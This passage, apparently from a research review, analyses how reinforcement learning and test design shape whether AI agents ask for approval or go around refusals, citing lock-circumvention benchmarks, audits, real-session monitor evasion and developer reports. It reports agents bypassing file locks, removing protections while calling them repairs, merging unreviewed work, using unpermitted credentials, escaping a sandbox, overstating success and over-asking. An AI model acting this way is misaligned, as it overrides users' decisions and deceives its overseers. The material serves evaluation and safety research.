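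Langlois and Everitt ran one experiment that breaks these conditions. An agent chose among three options worth 1, 0 and −1, and the supervisor favoured whichever options the policy made least likely. Evolution strategies learned to put most of the probability on the worst option, which led the supervisor to pick the best one, and earned 0.55 on average. REINFORCE, a simple ancestor of GRPO, earned −0.54, below Q-learning's −0.46. The paper leaves an exact account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work, but a likely explanation is that its update didn't account for how changing the policy would change the supervisor's response. The result does not undermine the inference for an ordinary approval gate, which receives only the proposed action, but it does matter for a supervisor who inspects or simulates the policy itself.

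GRPO also departs from pure reward maximisation because it divides by the standard deviation of a group's rewards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that this makes advantages larger when the rewards are close together. The division also shrinks the effect of a rare, heavy penalty. In the earlier example of the agent whose request the approver has refused, stopping earns 0.5, and going around the refusal earns 0.95, less a penalty of *B* = 10 in the 10% of cases that the scorer detects. Going around the refusal averages −0.05, so a reward maximiser should stop.

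Suppose that three attempts in a group of four stop and one goes around. The attempt that goes around has an advantage of +1.73 if the scorer misses it and −1.73 if the scorer catches it, however large *B* is. Its average advantage is 0.9 × 1.73 − 0.1 × 1.73 = +1.39, so training favours going around. The average remains positive when two or three of the four attempts go around, at about 0.70 and 0.37 respectively. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the average in the first case is −0.41 and training favours stopping. The size of the penalty matters again in much larger groups once going around is common, because nearly every group then contains a detected case. These figures are calculated from the formula, not observed in training, but they suggest that in small groups a designer should rely more on frequent detection than on a severe penalty.

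Training may not produce the behaviour that earns the most reward, even when it is clear what that behaviour is. In *Training Natural Schemers* (2026), the researchers monitored every training episode, and following the written policy always earned the most reward. Complying only when monitored therefore had no advantage over always complying, but the researchers still report that reinforcement learning can amplify behaviour that depends on oversight.

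### When every attempt asks, or none does

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that when all the attempts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, no matter how many attempts were wrong. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the penalty for drifting from the reference model can still have an effect, but this penalty is unrelated to the task.

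Suppose an agent asks about all ten files in every attempt at tidying the repository, and each time receives the same answers and earns the same reward. The group of attempts then contains no evidence that asking about two files would have scored higher. The same is true if in every attempt the agent deletes all ten files without asking.

If every attempt in a group begins with the same request for approval, training barely changes the agent's tendency to make that request, even when the attempts earn slightly different rewards. The request receives the sum of the group's advantages, which is always zero. Training can still change what the agent does after asking.

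If the model asks with probability *q* at some point in a task, the chance that a group of *G* attempts includes both some that ask and some that don't is 1 − *q*<sup>*G*</sup> − (1 − *q*)<sup>*G*</sup>.

| Chance that the model asks | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 87.5% | 99.2% | almost 100% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 57.0% | 99.9% |
| 99% | 3.9% | 7.7% | 47.4% |
| 99.9% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 6.2% |

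The figures are the same for a model that asks 10%, 1% or 0.1% of the time. A habit of asking about everything or about nothing therefore becomes harder to correct as it gets stronger. This may help explain why an agent that stops asking, like the one in the GRPO run described earlier, does not readily start again. An agent with good judgement also produces uniform groups, because it asks in every attempt at a risky task and in no attempt at a safe one. A designer therefore has to count uniform groups separately for actions that do and do not need approval.

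A common response is to discard uniform groups. *DAPO* (2025) keeps sampling until each batch contains only tasks with some successes and some failures, and reports reaching the same performance faster. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that the filter added considerable computation and, after about 75 steps, held back further improvement. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that discarding hard tasks does not recover what the model could have learned from them. The objection also applies to asking, since filtering cannot produce examples of asking if the model never asks. Sampling more attempts on the affected tasks can produce them, but the last row of the table shows how many attempts that may take.

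A designer can instead have the agent try both asking and answering from the same point, so that each choice has its own measured reward. *When to Ask, When to Answer* used this method to begin training a small model that chooses between the two. In 150 training dialogues, the researchers copied the environment at each step and played out both choices. Average reward after this stage ranged from 0.772 to 0.932 across runs, but after reinforcement learning all five runs scored 0.940 or 0.941. The study did not test the forced comparison separately, and it concerned clarification questions, but the same procedure would work for permission requests in any environment that a program can copy.

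### From overrides to approval requests

An agent chooses whether to ask for approval, whereas an override is imposed on it. In Langlois and Everitt's terms, asking is an available action with its own reward and consequences, and nobody modifies it. Q-learning would therefore learn the penalty for asking just as reward maximisation does. Its indifference to overrides would not stop an agent from avoiding asking because of that penalty.

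Overman and Bayati studied voluntary oversight, in which nobody could override the agent unless it asked. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to choose between acting and asking in tool-use scenarios, alongside a second model that played the human. The method adjusted the policy directly, as GRPO does, but forced some random choices so that training kept sampling both options. Across ten runs, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones, although in one run it asked at 19.3% of the safe ones. Such training can evidently teach an agent to ask selectively when the reward favours it. The experiment did not test whether an agent would go around a block, because this agent had no means of doing so.

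A gate that blocks actions automatically is closer to an override, but a language model can usually read the refusal. Orseau and Armstrong's method depends on keeping interruptions out of the agent's observations, and a written refusal puts them in. Langlois and Everitt note that if the algorithm records the action the agent proposed, an intervention that depends only on the agent's choice in that state becomes part of how the environment behaves, so even Q-learning learns to account for it. Transcripts of language-model agents record the proposed action and then the refusal, so switching to Q-learning would not by itself make such an agent indifferent to its gate.

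The agent can then stop or look for another route within the same episode, and no supervisor modifies that choice unless the gate also covers the new route. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) defines the best action under a final reward as a function of the entire history, which here includes the refusal. It also warns that a score based only on the latest step can miss earlier evidence that changes an action's value. Such a scorer could reward a step that looks harmless by itself but achieves what the approver refused ten steps earlier.

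A designer might try to restore the older guarantees by hiding refusals from training. Replacing the blocked action in the transcript with a harmless one would train the model on words it did not produce, and the slope formula above would no longer hold. Deleting the blocked attempts is also risky. Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories is likely to introduce a bias, and Composer learned to make invalid tool calls because its training discarded examples that contained them. Keeping blocked attempts in the data avoids both problems, but the designer then has to decide what reward to give them.

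## Testing whether an agent goes around a refusal

The reward and the learning algorithm give some idea of what training teaches, but they don't show what the trained agent does when it is blocked. Testing that requires a task that needs a blocked action and a legitimate way for the agent to stop and report the block. The result is the number of runs in which the agent brings about the blocked effect anyway.

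### Building the test

Suppose the user asks the agent to empty the repository's results folder, and the gate refuses to let it delete the two files inside. At the end of each run, the tester checks whether the files still exist, because searching the log for forbidden actions would probably miss the same actions the gate misses. The task must have no permitted solution. If the project's rules let the agent archive the files, doing so would be adapting to the block, which is what a user would want.

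Runs can end in several ways, and a single rate hides the differences between them:

| What the agent does after the block | Effect reached? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Names the block and stops | No | Stopping and reporting |
| Tries another route, fails, then reports the block | No | Attempt, reported |
| Tries other routes without success and never mentions the block | No | Attempt, unreported |
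| Gives up or claims success without mentioning the block | No | Silent failure |
| Reaches the effect and tells the user how | Yes | Going around, disclosed |
| Reaches the effect and does not tell the user how | Yes | Going around, undisclosed |

Runs in which the agent never encounters the block should be counted separately. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* includes a scenario in which the agent could misuse a colleague's login. It did so in only 1 to 6 of 100 runs, depending on the model, but in some runs it never came across the login.

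If none of *n* independent runs goes around the block, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the 95% confidence level. Ruling out a rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 runs without a workaround. Even then, repeating one task 300 times reveals little about how the agent behaves on other tasks.

The tester also makes three choices that can change the result. The first is whether to explain the block, since the agent may mistake an unexplained error for a fault. The second is whether to let the agent finish part of the task, so that it has something to deliver when it stops. The third is how realistic to make the setting, since an agent that suspects a test may behave differently.

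### Agents that meet a locked file

Agrawal, Gil and Scheurer built CircumEval (2026) to measure how often coding agents go around file locks. They put small bugs into FastAPI, a widely used framework for building web services, and asked agents to fix them. In five tasks, the faulty source file was read-only, while the tests were correct and editable. In the other three, the agent could edit the source file, but a correct fix would make a read-only test fail because that test checked for the faulty behaviour.

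The ordinary request did not mention the lock, so agents discovered it when an edit failed. The operating system also blocked the standard ways of removing it. A well-behaved agent would then name the locked file, describe the change it needed and stop. The researchers counted a run as going around the lock only if they found evidence of a workaround and the required test passed. They recorded failed workarounds separately.

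The agents were Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code, and GPT-5.4 in Codex. Each cell below gives the rate with the source file locked, then the rate with the test file locked. The ordinary request had 30 runs per task and the other prompts had 10.

| Prompt | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 100% / 40% | 89% / 66% | 99% / 94% |
| Pasted error log with "can you fix this?" | 98% / 20% | 94% / 20% | 10% / 0% |
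| Request plus "don't edit read only files" | 100% / 3% | 100% / 10% | 46% / 27% |
| Request plus a ban on workarounds | 24% / 0% | 22% / 3% | 94% / 33% |
| Ban on workarounds plus "report the issue and stop" | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Request plus an instruction to stop and report | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Only the two prompts that told the agent to stop and report brought every rate to zero. They were used in 480 runs, or 160 per agent, so each agent's true rate on these tasks could still be about 2%. The researchers suggest that the instruction makes reporting part of the job, so stopping no longer counts as failure. The agents were able to recognise the lock and stop, but without the instruction they usually did something else.

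The weaker instructions had inconsistent effects. In many runs, models read the ban on editing read-only files as covering only direct edits. The ban on workarounds cut the Claude agents' rates to about a quarter when source files were locked, but GPT-5.4's rate was 94%, about twice its rate under the milder warning. Part of the problem was the prompt's wording, which told agents not to "attempt to get access to it and create workarounds". Some models read this as advice to create a workaround instead of seeking access, and the researchers concede that the grammar allows this.

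The results fit the idea that agents stop more readily when they can finish part of the task. With the test file locked, an agent could fix the bug and report that one test now failed. With the source file locked, it could not deliver a fix without going around the lock, and every agent went around this lock more often than the one on the test file. But the two kinds of task also differed in other ways. For instance, the locked test contradicted the behaviour the user wanted. A cleaner comparison would keep the same lock and vary only how much other useful work the agent could finish.

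Eight tasks in one codebase also cannot establish how often an agent goes around a lock in general. The researchers built four more tasks in Datasette, a tool for exploring and publishing data, and ran each agent 20 times on each. The Claude agents went around the lock in 80% to 100% of runs on every task. GPT-5.4 did so in 95% of runs on one task and in none on the other three. Two of those three had a locked source file, and on tasks of that kind in FastAPI, GPT-5.4 had gone around the lock in 99% of runs.

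Most of the workarounds fixed the bug correctly by a route the lock did not cover. A smaller share made the test pass but left the bug in place. The difference affects the quality of the work, but an agent with no authority to change the code's behaviour oversteps even if its fix is correct. The researchers' first scorer missed one class of workaround because it looked only at files under version control. This is a practical reason to check the effect from outside the agent's workspace, for example by rebuilding the software from the protected files and testing it again.

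### Whether the lock looks like a rule or a fault

A read-only error may mean that somebody locked the file to protect it, or that a faulty installation left it with the wrong settings. Developers often run into such settings and usually repair them, so an agent that removes an unexplained lock may believe it is fixing its tools.

*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* tests this explanation with a locked-file scenario inspired by CircumEval. The method cuts a real coding session partway through. A language model called the auditor then plays the user and writes the results of the agent's tool calls, and a judge model scores only what the agent does after the cut. The study ran 900 audits across 100 sessions, three scenarios and three models.

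In the locked-file scenario, the models tried to get past the lock in 87 to 94 of 100 sessions. The researchers then repeated the same 100 sessions with a project rule that agents must not edit read-only files or change their permissions. With the rule, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro never tried to get past the lock, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13 sessions. Given sampling error alone, Kimi K3's true rate could be anywhere from about 8% to 21%, and the true rates of the other two could be as high as 4%.

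For GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, then, the original figure mostly measured what they do when nobody has told them that the lock is deliberate. They may still have recognized in some sessions that it was. In one session without the rule, GPT-5.6 Terra found that the file was deliberately protected and removed the protection, describing each step as a routine repair. It continued for another sixty messages without telling the user or restoring the lock.

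Kimi K3's remaining cases are mixed. In one, the model called the rule "a hard constraint from the project" and then looked for a way past it. In another, it tried to lift the lock, reread the rule, left the file alone and put the change in a file it was allowed to edit. That last step breaks the rule if the rule is meant to protect the behaviour the file controls and not just the file itself. A bare "no" from an approver can be ambiguous in the same way.

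CircumEval's warning not to edit read-only files had no such effect on the Claude agents, which went around every locked source file despite it. The audits used different models and a different rule, which also forbade changing permissions. CircumEval counted any workaround that made the required test pass, while the audits' judge looked for attempts to make the protected content writable or to write it by another route. The judge may therefore miss an agent that leaves the file alone and reproduces the intended change elsewhere, so a zero from it is weaker evidence than a zero from a check of whether the change took effect.

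The auditor also only simulated the lock in its replies, so the audits can show what agents tried but not whether a real lock would have stopped them. The judge seems reliable on this scenario, though the check was small. One human annotator reviewed ten sampled audits, agreed with the judge on eight, and could not decide the other two.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that stating a boundary can change how agents behave even when nothing blocks them. They gave coding agents harmless requests that invited overreach, such as cleaning up a folder that also held the only copy of some production credentials. Claude Code exceeded its authority in 0.0% of the paired scenarios when the prompt spelled out what the user consented to, and in 17.1% when the researchers removed only that statement. A good score for obeying a stated boundary therefore does not guarantee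 a good score for inferring an unstated one, or vice versa.

The product that runs the model also affects its behavior. In tests by Qu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 exceeded its authority in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the product. Rates were lowest in OpenHands, which asks before continuing. CircumEval tested each model only in its maker's own product, so its figures describe each model and product together, not the model alone.

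### Whether the agent suspects a test

The continuation audits start from real sessions to make them harder to recognise as tests. When a judge model compared audits with other real sessions, it picked the audit as more realistic 42% of the time. It picked the real sessions that the audits continued 43% of the time, and scenarios that an auditor built from scratch only 29% of the time.

No agent in the 900 audits stated that it was in a test. Five raised the possibility, compared with one in 100 of the original sessions. Three of the five were in the locked-file scenario, and in one, Kimi K3 questioned whether the lock was a "test/sandbox mechanism". Locks may prompt such comments more often than other obstacles do, but five cases are too few to be sure.

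These counts cover only suspicions that agents stated. Unstated suspicion could bias a rate in either direction. An agent might behave better because it expects to be watched, or it might treat the lock as a puzzle that the tester wants it to solve. Agrawal, Gil and Scheurer saw no sign of such suspicion in CircumEval's transcripts, but they had no access to the models' hidden reasoning.

### Refusals that agents accepted

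Some agents do stop when a system refuses them. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave agents jobs that required a web service, and the approved address refused the request. The documentation also described an older address, marked "do not use", that would have let the agent complete the job. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model) each worked through five repositories set up this way in three conditions: no rules file, a rules file and a neutral file of similar length.

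An automatic gate blocked requests to the older address in two conditions, one with no rules file and one with the rules file. All 15 runs in each condition ended with the agent stopping and reporting the refusal, though in one of the 30 the agent had first tried the forbidden older address and been blocked. Because of a scripting error, only the neutral-file condition ran without a gate. In that condition, the agent stopped and reported the refusal in 14 of 15 runs and successfully used the older address in the other.

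In 29 of the 30 gated runs, the agent never reached the gate. It accepted the refusal from the approved address and the warning on the alternative. These runs are good evidence that agents can accept a refusal, but they provide almost no evidence about how an agent reacts after a gate has caught it.

Dhuri's other two kinds of task tested whether agents would perform a destructive operation or follow an instruction planted in the material they had to read. Across all three kinds, the gate blocked at least one request in 5 of 90 runs, all by OpenCode. In one of these runs, OpenCode made seven forbidden requests before giving up. In all five runs without a rules file, it also used an access token it had found in the repository. When a rule forbade using credentials that the task had not supplied, the gate stopped one attempt and no such token reached the service.

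Several differences could explain why these agents stopped when CircumEval's agents did not. An explicit refusal from a service looks less like a fault than a file error does. The alternative route was prohibited in writing, whereas a codebase has many routes that nobody has thought to prohibit. Dhuri also tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The samples are small, so even if none of 15 runs went around the refusal, the true rate could be as high as 20%. Dhuri alone read and classified the final messages.

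### Persistence that breaks no rule

An agent that keeps trying after a denial may be looking for a permitted route. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 89 command-line tasks, first without restrictions and then under a strict policy that limited network access, file changes and administrative rights. They did not tell the agents about the policy. They confirmed that 82 of the tasks could still be solved without violating it.

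| Outcome on those 82 tasks | No restrictions | Strict policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The policy made agents fail more often but hardly made them stop sooner. Runs that hit the network restriction averaged 10.5 network denials, while runs that hit the limit on administrative rights averaged only 1.4 denials of those rights.

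Much of this persistence was what a user would want. All 82 tasks could be completed under the policy: the benchmark's own solution still worked on 50, and the researchers wrote compliant solutions for the other 32. An agent that cannot download software from one site and fetches it from an approved site instead has respected the restriction. The researchers read 200 runs on two tasks closely and attributed almost all of the extra cost to agents finding or building substitutes for what the policy had blocked. The count of denials therefore measures effort, and a tester has to check what each new attempt did before calling it misconduct.

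The figure for early stops counts only failed runs that were among the shortest tenth for their task, whether or not the agent reported anything. An agent that searched for an hour, found no permitted route and said so would be counted in a different category.

The remaining seven tasks had no permitted solution, so they come closest to testing whether an agent stops and reports the problem. Agents met at least one denial in 67.8% of runs on these tasks. The benchmark scores all of those runs as failures, including any where the agent correctly reported that the policy ruled out the task.

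### Rates in real coding sessions

Tests block the agent on purpose, so their rates are weak evidence of how often agents go around blocks in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, from the research organisation Transluce, examined about 8,600 real sessions. Some came from SWE-chat, a public collection also used by the continuation audits, and the rest came from Transluce's own work. A judge model checked the sessions for "monitor evasion", in which an agent weakens or skips a check on its work without the user's permission.

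| Sessions | Number | Any monitor evasion | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The severe rate across the two sets combined is about 1.1%. Severe cases had serious consequences or were flagrant. In one, an agent merged unreviewed work into a shared branch that required a person's approval, and the change went live automatically. Agents often justified such steps as "pragmatic" or "expedient", particularly when they thought the change was small.

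Monitor evasion is broader than going around a refusal. It includes skipping a required review when nothing has blocked the agent, and an action counts even if the agent discloses it. The category also misses cases, because many sessions contain no check to evade. Claude Opus 4.6 evaded a check in 16.0% of its SWE-chat sessions, far below its rates in CircumEval, where every run contained a lock. One user accounted for almost half of the severe cases, possibly because that user's projects had detailed review rules, which gave the agent more opportunities to break one. A low rate per session may therefore only mean that few sessions contained a rule.

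The judge also found that agents overstated their success in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of Transluce's own. A tester should therefore check the system's state to confirm that the agent stopped, and use its final message only to see whether it reported the block.

### What developers report

Developers can observe far more agent use than outside researchers can. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were given the beginnings of real coding sessions by OpenAI staff and continued them in a simulated environment. GPT-5.6 Sol took actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to more often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI says that absolute rates remained low and that it saw similar increases when it monitored real internal use.

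In one case, a user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines. When the model could not find them, it deleted three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work. In another, the user asked it to keep a data job running, and it restarted the job using stored credentials it did not have permission to use. Neither user had refused anything. The model treated an instruction as covering something the user had not authorised, as an agent might treat approval for one deletion as approval for similar ones.

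OpenAI attributes such behaviour to eagerness to finish the task and a habit of treating actions as allowed unless clearly prohibited. It suspects the increase comes partly from the model's greater persistence at its highest reasoning settings, and it has seen stronger effects when the system prompt stresses persistence. Testers should therefore run the agent with the same system prompt and reasoning setting that its users will have.

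*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* notes that Moonshot and Anthropic describe similar behaviour. In its report on Kimi K3, Moonshot acknowledges "excessive proactiveness" when the model meets minor problems or unclear intentions, and speculates that training on long tasks causes it. The audits support Moonshot's description of the behaviour, since Kimi K3 was the only one of the three models that kept trying to get past the lock after a rule forbade it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports rare attempts by Mythos 5 to get around restrictions to achieve some version of the user's goal.

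Mythos 5.1, a later model, shows the same tendency. The commentary *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* lists cases in which it worked around broken permission checks or overstated what the user had authorised. Anthropic says that cases involving disabled checks made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions and served the user's task, not a goal of the model's own. During external testing, Mythos 5.1 also exploited a sandbox flaw to read files outside the sandbox. Anthropic rates this as a low-severity incident.

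A rate per completion can look tiny even if agents often go around the blocks they run into. For example, if one completion in 1,000 runs into a block and agents go around a block in 0.01% of all completions, they do so in 10% of the completions that run into one. If developers also reported how many completions ran into a block, their figures would be easier to compare with test results.

### How far a file lock stands in for an approval gate

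A file lock, like an approval gate, can block one way of getting a result while leaving others open. A locked-file test therefore shows whether an agent looks for another way and whether it can find one. It is less reliable evidence of how often the agent would go around a person's refusal.

Locked-file tests probably overstate how often agents go around a refusal, for two reasons. First, an unexplained lock may be a fault, whereas a refusal from an approver is clearly a decision. Second, the user in CircumEval had asked for the change that the lock prevented, so a correct workaround gave the user the result they had requested. If a user refuses to let an agent delete experimental results, an agent that deletes them anyway does something the user has just said they do not want.

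In another respect, the tests may understate how often an agent goes around an approver's refusal. A lock stops the agent every time it tries the blocked action, but a refusal may be only a sentence in the conversation. Fifty steps later, the agent may find another way to remove the files, with nothing there to remind it of the refusal.

Locked-file tests also have no approver who could say yes, so they cannot show whether an agent would ask for permission at the right moment, narrow its request after a refusal, or stay within the limits of a partial approval. In these tests, the agent has nothing useful left to do after reporting the block, while a real approver might reply with an acceptable alternative.

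The closest published evidence therefore comes from two sources. One is the audits with a stated rule, in which two models never tried to get past the lock and Kimi K3 tried in 13% of sessions. The other is the runs in which Dhuri's agents accepted a service's refusal. Neither included an approver who considered a request and turned it down. The Codex snapshot described earlier did include one, a second agent, but it contained only seven denials.

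A tester could measure the gap directly by running the same task in three versions: one with an unexplained lock, one with the same lock and a written rule, and one with an approver who refuses to allow the effect and gives a reason. The available routes and the check on the effect would stay the same. A fourth version, in which the approver agrees, would show whether the agent can do the task when allowed, so that the tester does not mistake inability for obedience.

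## Testing whether an agent asks at the right times

Precision and recall measure whether an agent asks at the right times. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that it needed to ask, and recall is the share of the necessary questions that it did ask. Over-asking lowers precision, and ask-avoidance lowers recall. A test with a blocked action doesn't measure either one, because it shows what the agent does after a refusal.

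A raw count of requests measures neither. In the repository example, only the two result files need approval:

| What the agent does | Requests | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about the two result files | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Asks about two build outputs and deletes the results | 2 | 0% | 0% |
| Asks about all ten files | 10 | 20% | 100% |
| Never asks | 0 | undefined | 0% |

The number of approval requests doesn't show whether an agent asks at the right times. In a repository with two irreplaceable files, an agent that makes two requests may be asking about those files, or it may be asking about disposable files and then deleting the only copy of the results. Ten requests would be eight too many in this repository, but the right number in one with ten irreplaceable files.

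### One score for both errors

HiL-Bench, the benchmark of coding and database tasks by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), combines the two quantities in a score called Ask-F1:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps in its instructions, and an agent uncovers four of them by asking fifty questions. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%, whereas a plain average of the two would be 44%. Because Ask-F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, an agent gains little by asking far more questions than it needs to.

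Ask-F1 has a weakness that matters for permission requests, which is that it depends on the mix of tasks. An agent that asks about everything scores 33% if a fifth of the actions need approval, but 89% if four-fifths do. Precision has the same problem. If a share *π* of actions needs approval, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are again the chances that the agent asks when approval is needed and when it isn't, then

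precision = *πp*₁ / (*πp*₁ + (1 − *π*)*p*₀)

If *p*₁ is 90% and *p*₀ is 10%, precision is 90% when half the actions need approval but 32% when one in twenty does, even though the agent's judgement is the same. A tester should therefore report *p*₁ (the recall) and *p*₀ alongside any combined score.

### How HiL-Bench plants its gaps

HiL-Bench has 300 tasks, half of them software engineering problems and half database queries. Annotators started from tasks that leading models could already solve and planted three to five gaps in each, 1,131 in all. About 42% of the gaps are missing information, 36% are ambiguous requests and 22% are contradictions. For example, one task asks about "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

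A gap counted only if an agent could not work out or guess the answer. The annotators rejected gaps whose answer was a common default, such as three retries, because an experienced developer would fill those in correctly. Each task also had to pass two automatic checks. Reference models that could not ask had to fail at least 95% of the time, and at least one model had to succeed close to 90% of the time once it had all the answers.

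Agents discover most gaps only while working. In one check on the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's recall fell from 61% to 11% when it could ask questions but could not inspect the database or run queries. The same is probably true of permission, since an agent can't know that a file has no backup until it looks for one.

The simulated human is a fixed language model with a list of the gaps and their answers. If a question targets a gap, the model returns the exact answer. Otherwise it replies "irrelevant question". It recognised 91% of the questions that human labellers marked as relevant and rejected the rest. It also credits each question with at most one gap. A permission test should instead count every action that a request clearly covers, because a single request that names both result files is better than two separate ones.

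### What the models did

The table gives results for four models. A model passes a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeds.

| Model and task type | Pass rate, full information | Pass rate, must ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% | 1.7 |
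| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% | 6.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% | 1.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% | 4.7 |

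The number of questions an agent asks is a poor measure of whether it asks at the right times. Claude Opus 4.6 asked almost the same number on database and software tasks, but its precision and recall were about twice as high on the database tasks.

The two GPT models asked few questions, and about half of those were relevant. When they failed, they had usually acted on a wrong belief without noticing that anything was missing. Gemini found many more of the gaps in database tasks, but it did so with broad or badly aimed questions. Claude sometimes noticed a problem and still did not resolve it, which suggests that noticing a gap and asking about it are separate skills. A language model sorted the failures by cause. It attributed 20 of Claude's database failures to pursuing the wrong goal or inventing information, and in 8 of those Claude submitted its answer despite clear evidence that it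 was wrong.

The pass rates exaggerate differences in recall because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If a task has four gaps and an agent finds each one independently 61% of the time, it finds all four in about 14% of attempts, and does so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. This rough estimate is close to Claude's 39.3%. The same effect applies to permission. If a task has five actions that need approval and an agent asks before each one 90% of the time, it asks before all five in only 59% of such tasks.

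Trinh and colleagues describe these profiles as stable properties of model families, but their results for later models complicate that. GPT-5.5 found 53% of the gaps across both kinds of task, compared with 18% for GPT-5.3 Codex, at nearly the same precision. A tester should not assume that a new version asks like its predecessor.

Scores have risen a great deal since then. In early December 2026, the leaderboard that Trinh and colleagues maintain had Muse Wonder in first place with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33 and Grok 4.7 with 76.00. These are probably pass rates, since GPT-5.3 Codex has 4.33 there and had a combined pass rate of 4% in the paper. But old and new scores may not be comparable, because the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, rose from 24% to 38.33. The leaderboard also gives only one score per model, so it doesn't show whether the leaders ask better questions or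 just more of them.

Test results also depend on the product that runs the model. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding agents. With its default settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 passed 7% of tasks. When told that it must ask and would fail otherwise, it passed 53%, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. The best instructions for Claude Code raised its pass rate only from 3% to 15%. Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring answers from the code, but that rule made little difference to Codex. A low asking rate under default settings may therefore come from the product's instructions, so a tester should try at least one alternative set before attributing it to the model's training.

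### Over-clarifying and under-clarifying

Every task in HiL-Bench requires the agent to ask, so the benchmark cannot test whether an agent refrains from asking when it doesn't need to. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) cover both cases in *LHAW*. They deleted information from well-specified tasks, then ran agents on the altered tasks to classify them. If every attempt failed, the missing information was critical. If attempts ended differently, the task was divergent. If agents reliably filled in the missing information and succeeded, the deletion was benign. The final set has 285 tasks.

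A language model then labelled mistakes in every run in which the agent had asked something. It labelled GPT-5.2 as over-clarifying in 38% of these runs, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash and 12% for Gemini 3 Pro. The Gemini models under-clarified most often, in 31% of runs for Flash and 27% for Pro. GPT-5.2 also under-clarified in 21% of its runs, and a model can make both mistakes in the same task.

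These percentages exclude runs in which the agent asked nothing, which makes models that seldom ask look better. Gemini 3 Flash asked in half of its runs on one source of tasks, in 32% on another, and in none on the third, which consisted of software repairs. To measure ask-avoidance, a tester has to include the runs without questions in the denominator.

Some of GPT-5.2's many questions were useful. On the software repairs, the option to ask raised its pass rate from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained nothing. GPT-5.2's over-asking shows up on the benign tasks. On one set of 20, it passed 95% without the option to ask and 85% with it, a difference of only two tasks.

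Pu and colleagues also varied how available the user seemed. They told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was sitting beside it waiting for questions, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 runs, the model's questions fell from 266 to 124. The drop was at least partly selective. The model asked 0.99 times per run when the information was critical and the user was waiting, and 0.22 times when it was benign and the user was busy. The model also lost some useful answers, since the gain in completed steps from asking shrank from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points.

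### Raising the asking cost

An agent with judgement should ask less as asking becomes more expensive, and it should give up the least valuable questions first. Pathak and Krishna tested this with numbers instead of descriptions. With the repair costs and the imperfect person described earlier, their formula for a failed robot simplifies. If a question costs *c*, asking pays when the robot's chance of being right is below

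(8 − *c*)/8.5

The vision-language models they tested were right about 32% of the time when they had to diagnose a failed grasp from camera images. For such a model, the best policy switches from asking to acting at a cost of about 5.3:

| Cost of a question | Asking pays if the chance of being right is below | Best choice at 32% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | Ask |
| 3 | 0.59 | Ask |
| 6 | 0.24 | Act |
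| 10 | Never | Act |

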